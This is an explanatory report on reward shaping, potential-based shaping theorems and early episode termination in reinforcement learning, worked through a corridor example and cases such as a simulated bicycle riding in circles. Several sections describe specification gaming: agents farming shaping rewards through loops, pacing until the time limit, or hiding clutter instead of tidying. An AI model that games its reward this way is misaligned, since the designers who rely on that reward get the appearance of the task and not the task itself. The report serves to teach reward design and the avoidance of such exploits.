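# Reward Shaping and Early Episode Termination in Reinforcement Learning: How They Guide Training and How They Distort It

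## Rewards, episodes and how a policy is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards based on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. Engineers use this method to make robots walk, build game-playing programs and improve language models at mathematics and coding. Rewards for achieving the real goal often come too rarely for the program to learn from them, so engineers use techniques such as reward shaping and early termination. Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress, while early termination ends an attempt as soon as something goes wrong, such as a fall. Both can greatly speed up training, but they also change the problem the program is solving, and the best solution to the changed problem is sometimes not what the engineer intended.

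### The basic terms

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, a description of the current situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. In current systems, a neural network usually computes those probabilities, and training means changing the network's parameters. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to whatever ends it.

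The *return* is the total reward of an episode, counted from a given step onward. Designers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the seventh step adds 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3, to the return at the start. Without discounting (γ = 1), it adds the full 10. Tasks that never end need a γ below 1 to keep the return finite. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy, so the same state has a higher value under a skilled policy than under a clumsy one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

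*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. A reward for getting the mug into the sink would be the *task reward*, because that is what the designer wants achieved. The reward for bringing it closer is a *shaping reward*, which is there only to guide the learner. The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the two, called the *training reward*.

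### A corridor with a pit and a goal

A small example lets us work out most of the effects of shaping and termination by hand. A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode ends with reward 0 if the agent reaches the pit in cell 0, and with reward +10 if it reaches the goal in cell 10. All other steps give reward 0, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

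An agent that always moves right reaches the goal in seven steps with a return of 10. An agent that arrives on step 99 also gets 10, because the task reward doesn't depend on how long the agent takes. The pit carries no penalty, so an agent that falls in gets 0, the same as one that wanders until time runs out.

Now take an untrained agent that picks left or right by a coin flip. From cell *n* it reaches the goal before the pit with probability *n*/10, so the value of cell *n* under this policy is simply *n*: 3 at the start, 9 next to the goal. (The time limit lowers these figures slightly, since fewer than one episode in a hundred lasts the full 100 steps.)

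The same terms apply to training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms map onto that setting, and the table shows this mapping beside the corridor example. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Term | Corridor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the agent's cell | the prompt and the text written so far |
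| Action | one cell left or right | the next token |
| Episode | from cell 3 to pit, goal or step 100 | one whole response, up to an end marker or a maximum length |
| Reward | +10 at the goal, otherwise 0 | usually a single score at the end, such as whether the answer is correct |
| Discount factor | 1 | usually 1 |

### The policy gradient

A *policy gradient* method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, then makes each action more likely or less likely according to how its return compared with expectation. Without discounting, the rule is

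∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here θ is the policy's parameters and J(θ) is its expected return, so the left side is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the expected return fastest. On the right, π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that makes that action more probable. The bracket in front sets the size and sign of that change. It is the return that followed the action minus a *baseline* b(sₜ), normally an estimate of the state's value. E is the average over many episodes, which the algorithm estimates in practice by averaging over its batch.

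In the corridor, the coin-flip agent makes its first move from cell 3, where the baseline is 3. A step right leads to cell 4, where the expected return is 4, and a step left leads to cell 2, where it is 2. Relative to the baseline, a step right averages +1 and a step left −1, so on average the update shifts probability toward the right. Single episodes are much noisier. Each return is either 10 or 0, so the return minus the baseline is either +7 or −3, and an agent that steps left first and still reaches the goal has that left step reinforced at +7. The averages of +1 and −1 become clear only over many episodes.

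The baseline reduces the noise without changing the average. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to one, so a push of the same strength on every action cancels out on average. The typical push, however, gets smaller. For the first move, the average square of the bracket is 30 with no baseline and 21 with a baseline of 3. This gain is modest, but when all returns are large and differ only a little, an algorithm without a baseline uses most of its data to average out a number common to every action.

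*Bootstrapping* reduces the noise further by using the algorithm's own value estimate for the next state instead of waiting for the episode's actual outcome. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, write the resulting score of an action as r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. For a step right from cell 3, this gives 0 + 4 − 3 = +1 every time, whatever happens afterwards. The score is only as good as the estimates V, which are poor early in training. Any error in these estimates, including errors about what comes after an episode stops, passes directly into the policy.

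Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, normally relies on a learned value function. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists PPO among the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters. In language-model training, however, Yang and colleagues find that methods without a learned value function dominate and that nearly all methods score actions by the full observed return.

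### When the only reward lies at the goal

If no episode in a batch reaches the goal, every return is 0, and so is a baseline fitted to those returns. Every bracket in the formula is then 0, so the policy does not change. Bootstrapping does not help, because a value function trained only on rewards of 0 has no reward information to pass back from one state to another. Another batch collected with the same policy will most likely give the same result.

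The chance of reaching the goal depends on the initial policy. The coin-flip agent reaches it in about 30 percent of episodes, so it learns without trouble. An agent that moves right with probability 0.3 succeeds about once in 400 episodes, and one that moves right with probability 0.1 about once in 4.8 million. All three agents have the same reward and best policy, but the last will in practice never receive a signal. Distance to the goal also matters, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. If a single wrong step ended the episode, a coin-flipping agent would complete seven correct steps once in 128 attempts, and thirty about once in a billion.

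*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a policy which visits no rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however far it is from the best policy. In the paper's example of a chain of states with a reward at the far end, the chance that random exploration reaches the reward is exponentially small in the chain's length, and so are the gradient and many of its higher derivatives. A method that stops where the gradient is small would therefore stop at the untrained policy. Cho and Tran prove that, under their assumptions, the gradient of any policy that chooses its actions at random shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser. Yang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in language models, where the probability of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

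Experiments show that the effect is common but not universal. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) took robot benchmarks with carefully tuned training environments, removed one design choice at a time, and scored the resulting policies in an environment without that tuning. A simulated robot hand scored 38,777 when trained with every design choice in place, but 0 when trained with a sparse reward. A four-legged robot's score fell from −45 to −2,789. A simulated humanoid, however, still scored 5,237 with the sparse reward, compared with 7,554 with the full tuning. A sparse reward can be enough when early, clumsy behaviour already earns some of it.

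### What the designer specifies besides the task reward

Park and colleagues observe that most practitioners leave the learning algorithm unchanged and adjust the environment until training works. Four of those adjustments matter most for this report.

- **Shaping rewards.** A reward for every step toward cell 10 would give even the left-leaning agent something to learn from on its first successful step right.
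- **Terminal states.** After a *terminal state* the learner counts all future reward as zero. Some belong to the task, such as the goal. Others come from *early termination*, a rule that ends the episode before its time limit when a chosen condition holds.
- **The time limit.** In the corridor a limit of six steps would put the goal out of reach altogether, since it lies seven steps away. The designer also decides how the learner treats the stop. It can treat the last state as terminal, or it can treat the stop as *truncation*, a halt for convenience, and still count the reward that would have followed.
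- **The starting states.** The agent that moves right with probability 0.1 needs millions of episodes to reach the goal from cell 3. From cell 9 it gets there about once in nine.

The last of these can matter as much as the reward. When Park and colleagues replaced the varied starting states of their benchmarks with a single one, the robot hand's score again dropped to 0 and the humanoid's to 5,735, while the four-legged robot did slightly better than before. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) examined more of these design choices for simulated walking, including how often the controller acts and how strong the joints are. It concluded that they strongly affect whether training succeeds, and suggests that they contribute to the brittleness of many published results. A score therefore depends on both the algorithm and the environment.

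Each of these choices is part of what the agent learns to satisfy. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, therefore use "task specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. *Reward misspecification* means that the policy earning the most training reward is not the behaviour the designer wants. *Specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna and colleagues). For example, a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter can score well by hiding things under the table (Dharna and colleagues).

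The first term describes a reward and the second a behaviour, and one can occur without the other. A weak learner may never find the loophole in a faulty reward. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer algorithm would come closer to what the designer intended, so a correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Poor behaviour can also arise under a sound reward, as with the agent that almost never reaches cell 10, and distinguishing a wrong reward from a failed search requires formal tests.

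## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

For shaping rewards, such a test has existed since 1999, and a designer can apply it before training starts. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. They had real failures to explain, among them a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a soccer-playing agent that kept touching the ball instead of scoring. Their answer starts from a *potential function* Φ, which assigns every state a number, usually meant to say how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

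F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. According to the theorem, adding F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was, whatever the environment and whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ.

In the corridor, with its pit in cell 0 and its goal in cell 10, let each cell's potential be its number, except that the goal has potential 0 because a state in which the episode ends must have potential 0. Without discounting, the shaping reward is +1 for a step right and −1 for a step left, except on the step into the goal. An agent that walks straight from cell 3 to the goal receives +1 on each of its first six steps. The seventh step goes from potential 9 to potential 0, so the shaping reward is −9, and adding the goal's reward of 10 gives +1. The total is 7. An agent that walks straight from cell 3 into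 the pit receives −1 on each of three steps, for a total of −3.

Before shaping, the two returns were 10 and 0. Shaping lowers both by 3, the potential of the starting cell, so the gap is still 10. Detours don't change this, because the shaping rewards for a step right and a step back add up to zero.

### Why the sum cancels

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The learner discounts the shaping reward of step t by γᵗ, so that step adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the return. Written out, the first three steps add

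[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and the same thing happens all the way down the episode. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only its two ends survive:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) can't favour one policy over another, because s₀ is set before the agent acts. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes because γᵀ shrinks toward zero, provided the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer removes this term by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, shaping lowers the return of every episode from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀).

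This argument applies to each episode separately and assumes nothing about how the environment behaves, so it also covers environments with random transitions. The shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. If a policy comes within 1 percent of the best possible task return, shaping may change that percentage but not the gap in points. Klassen (2016) draws the same conclusion for near-optimal policies in general in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem.

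The original theorem concerns policies that observe the whole state, but the argument also covers agents that see only part of it, because the shaping rewards cancel along every path, however the agent picks its actions. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, for example, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a grid while seeing only a small window around themselves, and computed the potential from a full map the agents never saw.

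The same sum works from any later state as well. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, then shaping turns it into

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. Even a badly wrong potential therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. The table gives the corridor's undiscounted training rewards for three potentials, the last of which points the agent toward the pit.

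| Potential of cell n | Step right in mid-corridor | Step into the pit | Step into the goal | Return, straight to goal | Return, straight to pit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | +1 | −1 | +1 | 7 | −3 | 10 |
| n − 10 | +1 | +9 | +11 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| −n | −1 | +1 | +19 | 13 | 3 | 10 |

An agent trained with the third potential loses 1 for every step to the right until the last, which restores everything it lost. The best policy is still to walk right, but the agent may take far longer to learn it.

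With a discount factor below 1, the shaping rewards for a round trip can add up to more than zero. Take γ = 0.9 and the potential n − 10, so that cell 5 has potential −5 and cell 6 has −4. A step from 5 to 6 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4. The step back earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5, which is discounted to −0.45. The round trip therefore earns 0.95 in total, and it looks as if the agent could gain by repeating it.

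The agent can't raise its return by looping, because the 0.95 it gains on the round trip is shaping reward it would have received anyway. From cell 5, shaping adds exactly 5 to the return from the rest of the episode, whatever the agent does. After the round trip, the same 5 is still to come but arrives two steps later, so discounting reduces it to 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Adding the 0.95 gives 5 again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the theory, corrects a common misstatement on this point. Single steps of a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but the theorem rules out a policy that raises its whole return by looping.

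The cancellation depends on the γ in the formula. Parr (2024) mentions in *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, that practitioners sometimes omit it and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though the learner discounts. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a step right then earns 1 and the step back loses 0.9 after discounting. Each round trip leaves a net gain of 0.1, and no later shaping reward shrinks to offset it. The gain is small next to a goal reward of 10, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

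### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change of this kind that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. They write in their abstract that any other change "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a simple version of the argument that a shaping reward F must be potential-based if, from each state s, it adds up to the same discounted total G(s) along every endless path. The first step of a path, from s to s′, must earn G(s) − γG(s′), because the rest of the path is worth γG(s′). Setting Φ(s) = −G(s) turns this into γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form.

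If F is not potential-based, some state must have two onward paths with different totals of F, say 5 and 2. We can then build an environment in which the agent chooses between these paths and the task reward is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The second path is the right choice, but the training reward is 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so an agent that learns perfectly will take the first.

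This proof constructs an environment in which F does harm, but the designer may be working in a different one. For example, a penalty of 1 for falling into the corridor's pit is not potential-based. It would require a potential of 1 in cell 1, and therefore in every cell up to 9, because the steps between them carry no shaping. The step into the goal would then also need a penalty of 1. Yet the best policy in this corridor is the same with or without the pit penalty. The penalty would do harm in a corridor with a wall in front of the goal and a reward of 0.5 in the pit, where falling in is the best an agent can do.

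The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, so the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. Real designers usually know more. In a grid world, for instance, they know that the agent can't jump between distant cells. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds with such knowledge. Their version requires only that wherever two different next states are possible, the environment might allow the agent to choose between them, a condition they call distinguishing actions. If a designer knows that the world is a grid but not where its walls are, potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that is sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

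Designers who fully know the environment have more options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines two wider classes of harmless change for an environment whose transition probabilities are fixed. One moves reward between the random outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward, and the other covers any change that keeps the optimal policies optimal. The converse is best read as meaning that designers can add a potential-based reward without further justification, but must show that any other added reward does no harm in their particular environment.

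### The last state of an episode

The proof used up one assumption quickly: that the final state has potential 0. Nothing in the formula for F enforces it, and a designer who computes the potential from, say, distance will usually get a nonzero number there. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the consequences. If an episode stops in state s_N after N steps, its shaped return differs from the original return by

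γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions determine where and when the episode stops, so the first term can change which policy is best.

Grześ's example has a single decision. One action ends the episode in goal g₁ with a task reward of 0, and the other ends it in goal g₂ with a task reward of 100. The starting state has potential 0, g₁ has 1,000 and g₂ has 10. With shaping, the total reward is 1,000γ for entering g₁ and 100 + 10γ for entering g₂. The worse goal, g₁, therefore gives the higher total when 990γ > 100, or when γ is above about 0.10. Designers rarely use a discount factor near or below that. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 990 for g₁ and 109.9 for g₂.

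Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back by one state. In the corridor with potential n, an agent heading for the goal would keep the 6 points it collected up to cell 9 and finish with 16, while one heading for the pit would finish with −2. The gap between them would grow from 10 to 18. With a potential that rises steeply toward the pit, the same rule would make the pit the better choice.

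The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops and still give the shaping reward on the last step. In the two-goal example, both final steps then have a shaping reward of 0, and the returns are 0 and 100 as intended. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain why this works in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. On an ordinary step, the agent gains the potential of the new state and loses it on the next transition. When the episode ends there is no next transition, so any potential added on the last step would stay in the return.

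Zero is a convenient potential for final states, and the choice matters when rewards are discounted. If every final state had a potential of 10 and γ were 0.9, that potential would add 7.3 to the discounted return of an agent that stopped after 3 steps, 4.8 after 7 steps, and almost nothing after 99. The shaping reward would encourage the agent to end the episode soon, whether at the goal or in the pit. Without discounting, an equal potential at every possible stopping point would be harmless.

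#### Time limits

The agent's actions also determine where it is when an episode runs out of time. Suppose a designer sets the potential to zero in the pit and the goal but not at the corridor's limit of 100 steps, and let the potential of cell n now be 2n. Walking to the goal returns 10 − 6 = 4. An agent that paces back and forth next to the goal, and is in cell 9 when time runs out, keeps the potential of 18 and returns 18 − 6 = 12, so the best policy is to wait next to the goal. If the potential also drops to zero at the time limit, waiting returns −6 and walking to the goal is again better by 10.

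For this reason, Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko, applies the zero rule to time limits. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead left the potential in place when episodes timed out. Their limit was 324 steps and their discount factor was 0.99, so the leftover term was at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04, times the largest potential. Without discounting, the term would not have shrunk.

The correct practice depends on how the learner handles reward after the stop. If it counts all reward after the time limit as zero, the potential there must be zero. If it treats the stop as truncation, it adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. Under the training reward, a correct estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), where V is the value under the task reward alone. The −Φ(s_T) term cancels the Φ(s_T) left over from shaping, so also setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice. The error comes from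 using the potential rule for one case with the value rule for the other.

#### Two side effects of the zero rule

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends. Müller and Kudenko show that a constant c per step equals potential-based shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. For a step penalty of −1 at γ = 0.99, this potential is 100. If an episode ends, the zero rule requires its last step to carry a shaping reward of −100, which stands for all the later penalties that the agent avoids by finishing. Designers who add a step penalty normally leave out this final shaping reward and so change the task. Müller and Kudenko criticize earlier work on constant reward shifts for overlooking this.

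The other side effect is that shaping can reward bad endings. Many designers use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which makes it negative in every non-final state. Final states have a potential of 0, so stepping into any of them, even a bad one, raises the potential. In the table above, the potential n − 10 gives a shaping reward of 9 for stepping from cell 1 into the pit and only 1 for stepping away from it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated the effect for a grid crossed by a line of lava that ends the episode on contact. They used a potential based on straight-line distance and found that, halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step toward the goal earned about +0.12.

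The theorem still holds, because an agent that reaches the goal collects the same shaping total over its whole path, plus the goal reward. But an agent early in training has not yet seen that total, and in the experiments this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava during that period. The guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of successful learning, not to the agent's behavior during training.

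### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why potentials are harmless. The result concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken a fraction α of the way toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

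Two such learners train in the corridor with α = 0.5 and no discounting. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards based on the potential n. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts with the potential as its estimates, so both actions in cell 3 have the estimate 3. Both learners then step from cell 3 to cell 4 and get a task reward of 0.

- The shaped learner computes an error of 0 + (4 − 3) + 0 − 0 = +1 and raises its entry from 0 to 0.5.
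- The unshaped learner computes an error of 0 + 4 − 3 = +1 and raises its entry from 3 to 3.5.

Both entries rise by 0.5, and both learners now rate a step right in cell 3 half a point above a step left. Wiewiora proved by induction that, given the same experiences, the two tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). If both learners choose actions using only the differences between estimates within a state, they behave identically. This covers the usual rules, such as taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

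When value estimates are stored in a small table, a designer can drop the shaping reward and add the potential to the starting estimates instead. A bad potential therefore gives the learner wrong first guesses, which experience can correct at the expense of training time. The equivalence also gives another reason why the potential must be 0 at final states. The learner takes the value of a final state to be 0, so any other starting number there would be an error that experience never corrects.

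Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning and extended it to related algorithms that use tables. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. It is also hard to start a network at chosen values, which is one reason shaping rewards remain useful in practice.

A similar result holds for policy-gradient methods that bootstrap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping doesn't change the score these methods give an action, r + γV(s′) − V(s), if the value function has adjusted to V − Φ. For example, the coin-flip agent's value in cell n is n, the same as the potential, so with shaping all its values drop to 0. Its step right from cell 3 scored +1 without shaping, and with shaping it scores 1 + 0 − 0, which is again +1.

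The match is exact only if terminal states have zero potential, estimates at time limits are correct, and the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards. The agents in their own experiments did rescale them. Even so, the match suggests looking for any effect of potential-based shaping on such a learner in the period when its value function is still wrong, and in the places where the implementation departs from the theory.

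### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

A fixed potential over states limits the advice a designer can give. The designer may also want to encourage an action, such as braking in a certain state, or to improve the potential during training. Researchers have extended the theorem to cover both cases, but one of the extensions turned out to be wrong.

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The same telescoping sum then gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions, the action with the highest Q′ may not be the best one. The learner has to pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a) instead.

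In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended potential-based shaping to potentials that change over time. Their shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrives in the state. Each step still subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the sum cancels as before. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a potential that comes from a model trained on images and text and improves throughout training. It cites the 2012 theorem as the guarantee that using this changing potential introduces no bias.

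Bahrpeyma is more careful about such uses. Many algorithms store past transitions and train on them again later. If the stored reward combines the old potential of the first state with a newer potential for the second, the terms no longer match and the guarantee fails. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the correct form, though the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential is revised. Where the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, Bahrpeyma argues that the shaped problem is well defined only if those estimates count as part of the state, and that this does not justify claiming invariance for the original task. The shaping terms still cancel within a single episode in this case, but the learner has no fixed problem to converge on.

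In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed the most ambitious extension, dynamic potential-based advice, which was meant to accept any advice. An expert supplies an arbitrary reward for actions, and the algorithm learns a potential Φ(s, a) whose differences reproduce that reward. It trains Φ as a second value function on the expert's reward with the sign reversed. If Φ(s, a) equals minus the advice plus γΦ(s′, a′), then the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is exactly the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that because Φ starts at zero everywhere, the learner had nothing to add back and could choose the action with the highest Q′.

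*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the flaw. The amount missing from Q′ at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), so the starting potential Φ₀ is the right correction only for the first action. As soon as learning changes Φ, it biases the choice between actions. Time-varying potentials over states alone don't have this problem, because they subtract the same amount for every action.

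Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a grid of four cells with a reward of +1 at the goal and an "expert" who rewarded every move away from it. A learner without advice found the goal. The learner with dynamic potential-based advice did not settle on the best policy, and more random exploration didn't help. When it added back the current potential, it found the best policy despite the bad advice. But with a good expert, who rewarded moves toward the goal, the learner with this correction was slower than one without any advice. Good advice steadily lowers the learned potential, so the amount the learner adds back is more negative than the amounts that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the moves the expert recommends.

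Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, does not change the reward. The learner estimates the task's values and the advice's values separately, and adds them together when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0, after which the learner follows only the task's values. In the four-cell grid, the method found the best policy under both experts. In a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, it learned faster from good advice than a learner without advice.

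The objection to the older method is sound and rests more on algebra than on experiments. The case for the replacement is less complete. Behboudian and colleagues set how fast the advice faded by its quality, using 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, but a designer who already knows how good the advice is has less need of protection from it. The guarantee also comes from switching the advice off, so it depends on the learner still exploring enough afterwards to undo the effects of bad advice.

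Exploration bonuses raise the same problem. Many algorithms reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and such a bonus depends on what the agent has seen before, so no fixed potential over states produces it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, provided that the term left over at the end of the episode does not depend, on average, on the action the agent is about to take. The paper uses this condition to convert almost any bonus into one that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the method, in effect, lets the agent collect its bonuses during the episode and subtracts all of them on the last step.

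In the corridor, an agent that had earned 0.1 for each of six new cells would lose 0.6 on entering the goal. A long episode would end with a much larger deduction, long after the actions that earned the bonuses. The 2025 paper therefore adjusts the bonus at every step instead, using the learner's current value estimates to change it just enough that the best actions for the task remain best overall. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards are very rare, this kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while the earlier conversions did no better than training without a bonus, according to Bahrpeyma. The method's guarantee is weaker than the 1999 theorem because it holds only if training settles on stable policies, whereas the theorem holds for the reward itself and makes no assumption about the learner.

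## Shaping rewards that pay for activity instead of progress

A designer could use a simpler scheme than a potential function and give the corridor agent +1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step back. Everything else stays the same, including the goal reward of 10, the limit of 100 steps and the lack of discounting. An agent that walks straight to the goal takes seven steps to the right and earns 7 + 10 = 17. An agent that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 until time runs out steps right 50 times and earns 50, almost three times as much, without making any progress.

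An agent can earn even more, 53, by walking to cell 9 and then pacing between cells 8 and 9. If it can observe the time, it can pace until the last moment and enter the goal on step 99, for a total of 53 + 10 = 63. That agent reaches the goal in every episode, so a designer who tracked only the success rate would have no reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

### The loop test

Parr describes a condition that a designer can check by hand. Without discounting, the shaping rewards along any path that ends in the state where it began must sum to zero. The corridor's shaping reward violates this condition. A step right earns 1 and a step back earns 0, so the agent gains 1 from a loop that it can repeat.

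Raising the goal reward does not reliably fix the problem. For the straight walk to beat pacing, which earns 53, the goal reward would have to exceed 46, and a longer time limit would require an even larger one. With no time limit, no finite goal reward is enough. An agent that can observe the time will delay reaching the goal however large the goal reward is, because it can collect the shaping rewards first and the goal reward afterwards.

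Discounting limits what an agent can earn from a loop. Without a time limit, an agent shuttling from cell 3 earns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor | Shuttling forever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 16.2 |

The same shaping reward is harmless at γ = 0.9 but ruins the task at γ = 0.99. A loop whose shaping rewards add up to a positive total is therefore a warning sign, but how much damage it does depends on the rest of the problem, including γ.

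Discounting also changes the test, because even potential-based rewards can then add up to more than zero around a loop. If an agent earns a discounted total of L on a k-step loop through state s, repeating the loop forever earns it L/(1 − γᵏ). For a potential-based reward, this total is −Φ(s) for every loop through s. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, repeatedly stepping right and back from cell 3 earns 1/0.19, or 5.26, while repeatedly stepping left and back earns 0.9/0.19, or 4.74. These totals differ, so the corridor's reward cannot be potential-based.

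A negative sum is also a fault, because it penalizes an agent that has to retrace its steps, for example to fetch a key. A reward can also pass the test without being potential-based. For example, the penalty for falling into the pit passes because the episode ends there, so the penalty is never part of a loop.

The test also depends on what counts as the same state. If a video game's state includes a clock, the game never returns to exactly the same state and, strictly speaking, contains no loops. A language model's state is all the text so far, which only grows, but a coding model rewarded for every tool call could still collect that reward over and over. In such cases the designer has to use a looser test and ask whether the agent can repeat the rewarded event without getting any closer to the goal.

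### A bicycle and a soccer player

The best-known case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Balancing alone did not cause this problem. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998; Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") describes that stage. The agent observed the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. An agent that rode in circles forever would have avoided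 all punishment, which was appropriate because its only task was to stay up.

In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments on riding to a goal, the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Their explanation, which Klassen quotes, is that they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away.

A bicycle can't step back and forth as the corridor agent does, so it needs a wider loop. It earns reward on the half of each lap that leads toward the goal and loses none on the other half. If the reward had been one point per metre gained toward the goal, a lap with a radius of 50 metres would have earned 100 points. With the goal a kilometre away, ten laps would have earned as much shaping reward as riding straight there.

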